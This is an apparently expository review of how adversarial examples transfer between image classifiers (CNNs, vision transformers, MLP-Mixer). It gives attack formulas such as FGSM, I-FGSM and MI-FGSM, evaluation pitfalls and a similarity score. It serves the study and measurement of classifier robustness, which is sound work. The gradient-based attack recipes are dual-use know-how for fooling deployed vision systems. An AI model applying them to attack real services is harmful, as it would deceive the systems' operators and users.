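# Network architecture as a predictor of adversarial transfer between CNNs, vision transformers and MLP models

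## Adversarial examples, transfer attacks and the three network families

Adversarial transfer is the tendency of an image that fools one neural network to fool others as well. An image classifier is a function that maps an image's pixel values to one label from a fixed list. Its output depends on millions of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training until the classifier labels example images correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a change too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier give a wrong label, and they called the altered inputs adversarial examples. Many of these images also fooled networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on separate sets of images.

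Transfer was partial and depended on direction. On a set of handwritten digits, images crafted on a network with 200 units in each hidden layer fooled a network with 100 units per layer 20.3% of the time, while images crafted on the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time. The first set of images had been changed slightly more, which may explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. Stronger random noise fooled neither network.

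Most work since then uses ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 labels, and three broad families of network. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) scan a picture with small filters. Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and combine them using a computation called attention. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) models also work on patches but combine them with weights that stay fixed after training.

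### What a transfer attack assumes

In a transfer attack, the attacker has full access to the weights of one network, the surrogate. The attacker crafts adversarial examples on it and then tries them on a separate network, the target model, without knowing its design or querying it first. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, distinguish this setting from attacks that query the target model and use the scores or labels it returns. The attacker does need suitable training data. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, assume that the surrogate was trained on the same data as the target model or on similar data. Most experiments train both networks on ImageNet, which favors the attacker.

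Let $x$ be an image with correct label $y$, and let $J(f(x), y)$ be the loss of network $f$, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{x'} \; J(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } i.$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. A common choice is 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, about 6% of the range. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, stayed at or below 16 because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

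The formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. On ImageNet, that label can be close to the correct one, as when one breed of sled dog is mistaken for another. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, so the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reported that untargeted examples transferred readily between large ImageNet networks, while the methods of the time had trouble transferring the chosen label. The transfer rate of an untargeted attack is the share of adversarial examples that the target model misclassifies, and that of a targeted attack is the share to which the target model assigns the chosen label.

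An attacker who has the target model's weights does better than one who relies on transfer. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier of small ten-category images to resist attack. It kept 46% accuracy when the attacker had its weights and 64% under transfer attacks. Transfer matters because it lets attackers target systems whose weights they can't access. The adversarial examples in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service.

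### One gradient step, or many

These attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a list that gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated the loss near $x$ as a straight-line function. Under a per-pixel limit, the best move is then to push every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

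$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f(x), y)\big).$$

Their explanation of why such a small change does so much damage is arithmetic. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of typical size $m$. Changing each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though no value changes by more than $\epsilon$. For a 224 by 224 colour image, $n$ is 150,528. With values on a 0 to 1 scale, $\epsilon = 16/255$ and $m = 0.001$, the sum shifts by about 9.4, whereas changes of the same size with random signs would typically shift it by about 0.02.

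Goodfellow and his co-authors also offered linearity as the reason adversarial examples transfer between architectures, but that explanation has held up less well than the attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made up of many linear pieces. It found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, and that the FGSM direction crosses more pieces than a random direction does. FGSM therefore treats the loss as linear over a region where it is not, so a single long step is a crude way to increase it.

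The iterated form, I-FGSM, takes short steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(f(x_t), y))\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x.$$

The clipping operation pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same update written for any permitted set of changes, with a projection onto that set in place of the clip. Mądry and colleagues start it from random points inside the set. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running sum of past gradients, which gives MI-FGSM:

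$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(f(x_t), y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(f(x_t), y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}.$$

Setting $\mu = 0$ gives back I-FGSM. Transfer peaked near $\mu = 1$, where every past gradient counts equally.

Wang and colleagues ran all three attacks on the convolutional network ResNet-50, with a budget of 16 and ten steps for the iterated attacks. Each percentage is the share of 1,000 images that a network misclassified.

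| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |

Iterating the attack doubles its success on the surrogate and reduces it on every other network shown. Dong and colleagues explain this by analogy with training, where one long step underfits the surrogate and many greedy steps overfit it by reaching a region of high loss that other networks do not share. Momentum steadies the steps, and they measured that successive steps pointed in more similar directions with it than without it. They also allow a simpler explanation, in which steadier steps add up to a larger total change and the size of that change accounts for part of the improvement in transfer.

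Iterative attacks may transfer less well because they often don't use the full perturbation budget. Ten steps of 1.6 bring a pixel to the limit of 16 only if all ten go in the same direction. Wu and colleagues used five steps of 5 under a budget of 15, so three steps in the same direction were enough to reach the limit, and iterating raised transfer in most of their pairs. Transfer rose from 38.5% to 73.6% between two DenseNets and from 58.8% to 90.7% between two VGG networks. However, iterating still lowered transfer from those VGG networks to ResNets and DenseNets, for instance from 14.8% to 10.8% against ResNet-101.

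The gap between FGSM and I-FGSM also depends on which images are counted. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested two separately trained copies of one network. Among images that had fooled the first copy, FGSM transferred to the second 56% of the time and I-FGSM 46%. Over all images, the second copy's error rate was 52% under FGSM and 51% under I-FGSM. Extra steps probably fit the perturbation to the surrogate, which can increase transfer to a similar network and reduce it to a dissimilar one.

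### What the networks contain

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, across the picture. At each position it outputs a weighted sum of the values under the grid, with the same weights everywhere. One grid produces one feature map, or channel, and a layer produces many. A depthwise convolution gives each channel its own grid and does not mix channels. An activation function follows most convolutions. The classic choice is the ReLU, $\max(0, a)$, which replaces negative values with zero. Newer networks often use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Max-pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window.

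Normalization layers keep values in a workable range by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Batch normalization computes both per channel over a batch of training images and stores running averages, which it uses as constants after training. Layer normalization computes both from each image's own values.

A residual block outputs $z + f(z)$, where $z$ is its input and $f$ is a few layers. The skip connection carries $z$ unchanged. This design made very deep networks trainable, and vision transformers and MLP models use it too.

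A vision transformer begins with a stem that cuts the image into square patches. An image of height $h$ and width $w$ yields $hw/p^2$ patches of side $p$ (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021), so a 224×224 image with 16×16 patches yields 196. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a learned position embedding to it. The original design, from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), also adds a class token to the sequence, which the network uses to predict the label.

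Blocks of self-attention then alternate with small MLPs that treat each token separately. Self-attention derives three vectors from every token, a query, a key and a value, and stacks them into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. Its output is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Each token thus receives a weighted average of all the values, with weights that depend on the image. Convolution ties neighbouring pixels together at every layer, whereas this design uses the two-dimensional layout very little after the patches are cut.

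*MLP-Mixer* (2021) dropped attention as well. Put the tokens in a table $X$ with one row per patch and one column per channel. A Mixer layer computes

$$U = X + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(X)\big), \qquad Y = U + \sigma\big(\mathrm{LN}(U)\,W_3\big)\,W_4,$$

where LN is layer normalization and $\sigma$ is GELU. The first formula is token mixing: it works down each column and moves information between patches. The second is channel mixing: it works along each row, inside one patch. The weights $W_1$ to $W_4$ are the same for every image. The Mixer paper points out that such a network is an extreme kind of CNN, with 1 by 1 convolutions for channel mixing and image-sized depthwise convolutions for token mixing. The borders between the families are therefore less sharp than the names suggest.

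Studies of adversarial transfer often use the nine models below. The descriptions of the four older CNNs follow *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), and the stem sizes follow *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022).

| Model | Family | Distinguishing fact |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | CNN | A plain stack of 3 by 3 convolutions with no skip connections; 138 million weights in the 16-layer version |
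| Inception | CNN | Parallel branches with filters of different sizes, stacked into one output |
| ResNet | CNN | Residual blocks; a 7 by 7 convolution and pooling as the stem |
| DenseNet | CNN | Each layer in a block takes in the outputs of all earlier layers in that block |
| ConvNeXt | CNN | Convolutions throughout, but with the 4 by 4 patch stem, layer normalization and GELU typical of transformers |
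| ViT | Vision transformer | Self-attention across all patches of 16 by 16 pixels at every layer |
| DeiT | Vision transformer | The ViT design, trained on ImageNet alone with heavy image augmentation |
| Swin | Vision transformer | Attention inside small windows that shift from layer to layer, starting from 4 by 4 patches |
| MLP-Mixer | MLP model | Fixed token-mixing weights in place of attention |

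### How the gradient reaches the pixels

Every attack above needs $\nabla_x J$, and backpropagation supplies it. The procedure starts at the loss and works backwards, multiplying at each layer by that layer's table of derivatives. If $z_{l}$ goes into layer $l$ and $z_{l+1}$ comes out, then

$$\nabla_{z_l} J = \left(\frac{\partial z_{l+1}}{\partial z_l}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{z_{l+1}} J.$$

Network components change the gradient differently during backpropagation. A convolution spreads each incoming gradient value over the input window used to compute that output. A ReLU passes the gradient where its input was positive and blocks it where the input was negative. Max-pooling sends the whole gradient to the position that held the largest value. At inference, batch normalization multiplies each channel's gradient by a constant. In layer normalization, the gradient also flows through the mean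 and standard deviation, since both depend on the image. In attention, it flows through both the values and the attention weights.

In a residual block the derivative of $z + f(z)$ is $I + F$, where $I$ is the identity, which leaves the gradient unchanged, and $F$ is the derivative of $f$. Two blocks in a row give

$$(I + F_1)(I + F_2) = I + F_1 + F_2 + F_1F_2,$$

which is four separate paths from the loss back to the input. ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks and hence $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ such paths, from one that skips every block to one that passes through all of them. A VGG network has no skips, so its gradient must pass through every layer.

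The backward pass reaches the stem last, and the stem's layout can show in the resulting gradient. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work on video classifiers in which the easily attacked frames recur at regular intervals, for example every fourth frame, because of how the stem groups its input.

An attacker can alter this backward pass because the surrogate's gradient is used only to choose a direction. The attacker can shrink the contribution of one path, or backpropagate through a ReLU as if it were the identity, without changing the surrogate's predictions. Wang and colleagues classify attacks that modify the surrogate's forward or backward pass as model-related. Such changes can also show how parts of an architecture affect transfer. If weakening one path raises transfer, the gradient along that path was probably more specific to the surrogate than the rest.

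### The question

The similarity of two architectures cannot fully predict adversarial transfer between them, because similarity is the same in both directions and transfer is not. Wu and colleagues found that I-FGSM examples crafted on a DenseNet fooled a VGG network 58.7% of the time, compared with 15.9% in the other direction. An account of transfer therefore also has to explain what makes a network a strong surrogate and what makes it a fragile target.

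Knowing that a surrogate is a VGG network is not enough to predict how well its adversarial examples transfer. Su and colleagues tested 306 ordered pairs of ImageNet networks and found that examples crafted on VGG networks transferred very well to all the other models. Wu and colleagues, in experiments published the same year, found that VGG networks were the weakest surrogates against ResNets and DenseNets. The batch normalization in their VGG networks is one of several possible explanations for the difference, since the two studies also used different attacks.

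In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) scored how similar the internal activations of many CNNs were and fitted a decision tree to predict transfer from the scores. Its accuracy exceeded 90% for some kinds of attack, but the results varied considerably between subsets of the data. The method also needs access to both trained networks, which an attacker who knows only the target's architecture would not have.

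Networks with different architectures usually also differ in training recipe and accuracy, and either can affect transfer. Hwang and colleagues limited these differences by comparing only models with ImageNet accuracy between 79% and 83% and excluding those with unusual training, such as extra data.

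## Measuring transfer: source strength, target fragility and similarity

Researchers usually report transfer as a matrix with one row for each surrogate and one column for each target model. The entry $T_{st}$ is the transfer rate from surrogate $s$ to target $t$. Diagonal entries, where the surrogate is also the target, are close to 100% for iterated attacks, so only the off-diagonal entries measure transfer.

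### Three quantities in one entry

Source strength is how well a surrogate's adversarial examples transfer on average, and it raises or lowers a whole row of the matrix. Target fragility is how easily adversarial examples from many surrogates fool a network, and it raises or lowers a whole column. The rest of an entry belongs to the particular pair, and similarity between the two networks should appear there. As a sum,

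$$T_{st} = m + a_s + b_t + c_{st},$$

where $m$ is the mean of the off-diagonal entries, $a_s$ is the source strength of $s$, $b_t$ is the fragility of $t$, and $c_{st}$ is the pair term. Source strength and fragility are deviations from the mean.

Network $s$ is exactly as similar to $t$ as $t$ is to $s$, so a pair term that measures similarity satisfies $c_{st} = c_{ts}$. Nothing ties $a_s$ to $b_s$, because they describe the same network in different roles. Subtracting one direction from the other gives

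$$T_{st} - T_{ts} = (a_s - b_s) - (a_t - b_t).$$

The pair term cancels, so any gap between the two directions of transfer comes from source strength and target fragility. Wu and colleagues' DenseNet examples fooled a VGG network far more often than the reverse, which could mean that the DenseNet was a strong source, that the VGG network was a fragile target, or both. Separating these explanations requires the other rows and columns of a matrix. They can also be used to test the formula, because the gap between networks A and C should equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If it doesn't, the pair term depends on direction and is not simply similarity.

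A target's fragility can matter more than its similarity to the source model. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) crafted adversarial examples on a small CNN that reads handwritten digits. On average, the examples fooled 8% of 100 other CNNs with the same design and training data, but 74% of 100 random forests, which are collections of decision trees and have little in common with a CNN.

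Averaging the two directions does not isolate similarity either. The average equals $m + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_s + b_s + a_t + b_t) + c_{st}$, so two fragile networks get a high score even if their failures are largely unrelated. This affects any score that combines both directions into one number, such as the similarity score of Hwang and colleagues.

### A worked example with two linear classifiers

Direction matters even for the simplest possible models. Take two classifiers that look at four pixel values and compute a weighted sum, with weights $w = (3, 1, -2, 0.5)$ and $v = (2, -1, -1, 4)$. Each answers "yes" when its sum is positive. To turn a "yes" into a "no", FGSM on $w$ subtracts $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)$ from the image, where $\mathrm{sign}(w) = (1, 1, -1, 1)$. This lowers the score of $v$ by

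$$\epsilon\,(2 - 1 + 1 + 4) = 6\epsilon.$$

FGSM on $v$ uses $\mathrm{sign}(v) = (1, -1, -1, 1)$ and lowers the score of $w$ by $\epsilon\,(3 - 1 + 2 + 0.5) = 4.5\epsilon$.

| Attack crafted on | Drop in the score of $w$ | Drop in the score of $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ | $6.5\epsilon$ | $6\epsilon$ |
| $v$ | $4.5\epsilon$ | $8\epsilon$ |

The diagonal entries are the largest drops the budget allows. The attack from $w$ causes 75% of the largest possible drop for $v$, and the attack from $v$ causes 69% of the largest possible drop for $w$. The two weight vectors differ in sign only at the second pixel, so each attack changes that pixel in the wrong direction for the other model. This reduces the drop by $2\epsilon$ in both cases, but $w$ has less total weight, so its largest possible drop is smaller and the reduction is a larger share of it.

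The cosine of the angle between the weight vectors is $9 / \sqrt{14.25 \times 22} \approx 0.51$, whichever model is the surrogate. If the budget limited the Euclidean length of the change instead of each pixel, the best attack would follow the surrogate's weight vector, and both attacks would achieve 51% of the possible damage. The asymmetry in these shares therefore comes from the per-pixel budget, under which the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's weights.

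Whether a label changes also depends on the margin, the distance of the score from zero. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.1$ and both models give the image a score of 0.5. The attack from $w$ lowers the score of $v$ by 0.6, which flips its label, while the attack from $v$ lowers the score of $w$ by 0.45, which does not. For an image that scores 0.7 on $v$ and 0.4 on $w$, only the attack from $v$ succeeds. A transfer rate is an average over images, so it depends on the choice of images as well as on the two networks.

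### Gradient alignment, smoothness and a lower bound

In a real network the gradient plays the role of the weight vector, and it changes from image to image. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measure gradient alignment between a surrogate $f$ and a target $g$ as the cosine between their loss gradients:

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\nabla_x J(f(x),y) \cdot \nabla_x J(g(x),y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(f(x),y) \rVert_2 \, \lVert \nabla_x J(g(x),y) \rVert_2}.$$

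A value of 1 means the same small change raises both losses fastest, and 0 means the two directions of fastest increase are at right angles. Swapping $f$ and $g$ leaves $S$ unchanged.

Smoothness describes how slowly a model's gradient changes as the image changes. Zhang and colleagues measure it with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. This eigenvalue measures the sharpest curvature, so smaller values mean a smoother model. On a smooth surrogate, a direction that raises the loss at the original image still raises it some distance away. If the surrogate is sharply curved, the attack may follow bends in the loss surface that only the surrogate has.

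An adapted version of an earlier theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of transfer. A transfer counts only when both models classify the clean image correctly and misclassify the altered one. The bound depends on four properties of the surrogate or the surrogate-target pair.

The surrogate fooling rate is the probability that the altered image fools the surrogate. The bound rises with this rate, because an image counts as a transfer only if it fools the surrogate. Strong iterated attacks bring the rate close to 1.

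Natural risk is the share of clean images that a model misclassifies. The bound falls by the sum of the two models' natural risks. Two ImageNet networks with 80% accuracy each have a natural risk of 0.2, so the bound falls by 0.4 regardless of the attack. The sum is the same whichever model is the source, so natural risk does not contribute to the difference between transfer directions.

A smoother surrogate raises the bound because its loss has less curvature to help the attack. A successful attack must therefore have moved a long way along the surrogate's gradient, which the target may share. The curvature and steepness of the target's loss enter the bound through a separate constant, and a target with a steep, gently curved loss is easier to fool.

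Similarity enters as a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{2 - 2S}$. This is the distance between the two gradients when both are scaled to length one, so it is zero for parallel gradients and about 1.41 for gradients at right angles. The theorem uses $S$ for the least aligned image in the distribution.

That last detail makes the bound a weak numerical prediction. When the target's constant is small, as Zhang and colleagues argue it is, the penalty is roughly the surrogate fooling rate times $\sqrt{2 - 2S}$. At $S = 0.5$ the penalty cancels the whole fooling rate, so the bound guarantees nothing for two networks whose cosine falls below 0.5 on even one image. The bound is more useful as a list of the factors that matter and the direction of each one's effect.

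Zhang and colleagues tested those directions with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples to make it resist them. As they increased the budget used to train the surrogates, transfer to other networks first rose and then fell. Smoothness improved quickly at small budgets and then levelled off, while gradient alignment with the targets kept declining. This pattern fits a trade-off between smoothness and alignment, but it does not prove that these two factors cause the rise and fall, because adversarial training also changes other properties of a network.

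### Images the target already gets wrong

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) points out that under the usual definition an attack succeeds by default if the target misclassified the original image. The attacker could return the image unchanged. If a target misclassifies a share $e$ of clean images and an attack fools a share $r$ of the remaining ones, the reported rate is about

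$$R = e + (1 - e)\,r.$$

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues counts every misclassified image as a success and gives no error rates for clean images. One of its targets is a network adversarially trained with the method from *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020). With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FGSM reaches 40.0% on this target, I-FGSM 39.7% and MI-FGSM 40.6%. On VGG-16, the rates of the same three attacks span more than 20 points. The close agreement on the adversarially trained target suggests that something other than the attack sets the rate there.

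Clean errors are the most likely explanation. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), a ResNet-50 trained against a perturbation budget of 4/255 labelled 60.2% of clean ImageNet images correctly, an error rate of 39.8%. That was a different network, and clean accuracy varies with the training method. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) lists clean accuracies of 63% to 67% for three methods at the same budget. All but one of the benchmark's targeted attacks reach at most 0.3% on the adversarially trained target, which also fits this explanation because a network's ordinary mistakes would rarely match the label the attacker chose. Weak transfer would also produce rates near zero, so this evidence is less decisive than the agreement among the untargeted attacks.

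Natural error explains the 40% but not the higher rates. If $e$ is 39%, I-FGSM fools only about 1% of the images that the target would otherwise get right. By the same measure, DeCoWA, which warps the image at each step, fools about 19% (50.5% reported), and DRA, which first fine-tunes the surrogate, fools about 52% (70.8% reported). DRA's reported rate is less than twice that of I-FGSM, but its corrected rate is about fifty times as high.

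Low rates on ordinary networks need the same caution. If the benchmark's ViT misclassified even 4% of the clean images, more than half of the 7.5% reported for I-FGSM would be errors the model makes without any attack.

A target can look fragile because it already misclassifies clean images. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on medical images, Inception-v3 misclassified 81.2% to 82.4% of adversarial examples whichever other CNN was the surrogate, while ResNet-50 misclassified 72.0% to 73.5%. It concludes that ResNet-50 was the most resistant target. However, the study used ImageNet weights without fine-tuning them on the medical images, so the networks probably got many clean images wrong. Six quite different attacks also had average misclassification rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. Each target's nearly constant rate may mostly reflect its errors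 before the attack.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite on ImageNet, where Inception-v3 was the hardest CNN to fool. PGD examples from ResNet-50 fooled it 12.2% of the time, compared with 40.9% for VGG-16 and 49.0% for DenseNet-121. The paper used 5,000 images that all seven of its surrogates, including Inception-v3, classified correctly, so the Inception-v3 figure excludes natural error.

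Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, keep only images that all ten of their networks classify correctly. Every target then has 100% clean accuracy, so any error must come from the attack. But the filter favours easy images, which probably lie farther from the networks' decision boundaries and are harder to attack. Adding one inaccurate network to the study would shrink the image set further and change every entry in the matrix.

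Yu and colleagues also count transfer only among images that fooled the surrogate. This suits a comparison of targets, but it can make a weak attack look better than it is, because the few images with which it fools the surrogate tend to be the easiest. That probably explains why FGSM looked better than I-FGSM in Kurakin and colleagues' comparison until they counted all images.

### Input size, budget and baselines

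Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop an image before processing it. For ResNet-50, the standard procedure is to resize to 256 by 256 pixels and crop to the central 224 by 224. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and can blur a perturbation that relies on exact pixel values. Many earlier studies skipped these steps and fed adversarial examples straight into the target. When Li and colleagues restored each target's own procedure, average accuracy on the same I-FGSM examples rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. Every target had classified the clean images correctly, so each error was a successful transfer, and the transfer rate fell by roughly an eighth.

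The effect may differ between architectures. Inception-v3 takes 299 by 299 pixel images, while most of the networks researchers compare it with take 224 by 224. Yu and colleagues resized images to fit each network, so blurring may account for some of the resistance they saw in Inception-v3. They suggest that its unusual factorized convolutions are the cause, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues add that many studies test adversarial examples as floating-point arrays, whereas a real attacker has to save an image file, which rounds the values.

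Transfer rises steeply with the perturbation budget, which differs between studies. Zhang and colleagues attacked networks on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 surrogate. Transfer to VGG-16 was 11.2% at a budget of 4, 28.7% at 8 and 61.7% at 16. Li and colleagues used a budget of 8 with 100 steps, Yu and colleagues 16 with 40 steps, and Wang and colleagues 16 with 10 steps, so their figures for the same pair of networks are not comparable.

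The budget also changes the measured gap between two targets. In the ImageNette experiment, DenseNet-121 was more fragile than VGG-16 by 6 points at a budget of 4 and by 20 points at 16. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the gap shrank from 28 points to 8 as the budget grew, because both rates were approaching 100%. Source strength and target fragility therefore depend on the budget, and comparisons work best where rates are far from both 0% and 100%.

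The choice of attack can change how targets rank by transfer rate, as well as the rates themselves. Yu and colleagues tested TI, an attack that blurs the gradient to make it less sensitive to small shifts of the image. With ResNet-50 as the source, TI lowered transfer to VGG-16 from 40.9% to 31.2% but raised transfer to Inception-v3 from 12.2% to 14.2%.

Weak baselines are a particular problem for claims about design features. The evidence is often that an attack that changes the gradient through one component transfers better than I-FGSM, which is easy to beat. Li and colleagues note that many methods had been tested only on top of I-FGSM, and they found that combining random noise, dropped patches, resizing, shifting and momentum gave a much stronger starting point. If a gain disappears when the attack is added to this combination, it may have little to do with the component. Wang and colleagues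 found the same weakness among gradient-based attacks, where some newer methods do worse than an older one. VMI-FGSM (2021), which reduces the variation of the gradient between nearby images, averages 52.7% over their thirteen targets, while AI-FGTM (2022) and AdaMSI-FGM (2024) average 36.3% and 39.9%.

### Accuracy and training recipe

The training recipe alone can greatly change source strength. Zhang and colleagues kept the surrogate architecture fixed at ResNet-50 and varied the training. The table gives untargeted transfer rates in percent on ImageNette at a perturbation budget of 16. The augmentation and label-smoothing rows each use the stronger of two settings.

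| Training of the surrogate | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7 | 81.4 | 49.3 |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 29.3 | 29.2 | 24.1 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 19.3 | 18.3 | 17.0 |
| Label smoothing (softens the correct answers) | 20.0 | 23.1 | 18.6 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization (seeks weights in flat regions of the loss) | 91.4 | 97.1 | 81.0 |
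| Adversarial training | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.5 |

Transfer to VGG-16 ranges from 19.3% to 96.5% with the same source architecture. A study comparing a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix to a DenseNet trained in the standard way could mistakenly attribute all of this difference to architecture. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) treats robust models as better sources for transfer attacks.

The effect is especially relevant to vision transformers, which are usually trained with heavy augmentation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the default training of ViTs may limit their strength as sources. Training can also vary within one architecture. Wang and colleagues warn that the widely used torchvision library now offers ResNet weights trained with stronger augmentation, which are more robust than the old ones, so two papers that report on "ResNet-50" may have tested quite different networks.

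Matching networks on accuracy solves only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that the augmentations that gave the most accurate surrogates also gave the worst transfer, so two networks with the same accuracy can still differ widely in source strength. A stricter test of an architectural claim would be to train each architecture several times under one recipe, then repeat the comparison under another to see whether the ranking holds.

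### Average rates and single images

Even a careful transfer matrix gives only averages over images. Katzir and Elovici tested how well an attacker could predict whether a single adversarial example would fool a target, and gave the attacker nearly every advantage. They trained 101 copies of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random initial weights, then used one as the surrogate and the other 100 as targets. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 100 images, and on average an example fooled a target 36% of the time.

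The standard deviation of the transfer rate was 0.45 over all 10,000 examples, but 0.19 among examples made from the same image. Most of the variation therefore came from the choice of image. Examples made from some images transferred to nearly all targets, while those made from many others transferred to almost none. Different perturbations of the same image also often fooled different sets of targets.

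A further experiment used 102 copies, two as surrogates and 100 as targets. The attack settings were identical for both surrogates, so only the initial weights could make the outcomes differ. Matching examples from the two surrogates had the same outcome in 80% of cases, but agreement fell to 27% after Katzir and Elovici removed examples that fooled no target. These percentages imply that the remaining cases also made up about 27% of the total, so average transfer was at most about 27%, compared with 36% in the previous experiment. Initial weights may thus affect a surrogate's average source strength as well as which of its examples transfer.

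These differences limit what architecture can predict. All the networks had the same architecture, so even an attacker who knew every detail of it could not have used it to predict which of the 100 targets a given example would fool. At best, it could have helped the attacker estimate the average.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that predicting single transfers is practically impossible and that the threat to real systems is much smaller than people assume. Their choice of attack makes this conclusion stronger than it should be. They used a version of HopSkipJump, which moves along the surrogate's decision boundary and produces examples very close to it, so a small difference between two networks' boundaries is enough to change the outcome. Attacks that use the full perturbation budget push images well past the boundary, so their outcomes depend less on its exact position. Stronger attacks have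 since made some single cases predictable. OPS, a 2025 attack in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, combines many image transformations with random perturbations, and its examples from ResNet-50 fool VGG-16 98.8% of the time and ViT 90.6%.

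## How much of transfer the architecture explains

Architecture can at best predict average transfer, so testing its influence requires many networks. Hwang and colleagues measured transfer between all 2,346 pairs of 69 ImageNet classifiers. They took the networks from PyTorch Image Models, a public library of trained models, and kept only those with accuracy between 79% and 83%. They excluded networks trained on extra data, networks trained by distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, and networks with unusually small or large input images.

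### One score for both directions

Their measure, Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT), turns the two transfer rates of a pair into one number. For networks $A$ and $B$, they crafted adversarial examples on each with 50 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 8/255, drawing on 5,000 validation images. The score is

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \log\left[\max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\ \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x\in X_{AB}} \Big(\mathbb{1}[A(x_B)\neq y] + \mathbb{1}[B(x_A)\neq y]\Big)\right\}\right].$$

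Here $X_{AB}$ is the set of images that both networks label correctly, $x_A$ is the adversarial example crafted on $A$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The small constant $\varepsilon_s$ keeps the logarithm finite when no examples transfer. The second term in the braces is the average of the two transfer rates in percent. If $A$'s examples fool $B$ 30% of the time and $B$'s fool $A$ 10% of the time, the average is 20% and the score is 3.00. The maximum score is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.61, and each drop of 0.69 in the score halves the average rate.

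Each pair of networks is compared only on images that both classify correctly. This excludes natural errors without limiting all 69 networks to one small set of easy images. Two networks with 80% accuracy will both be correct on at least 3,000 of the 5,000 images. Sampling noise is small. For the pair ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, the average rate had a standard deviation of 0.77 percentage points across ten samples of 5,000 images.

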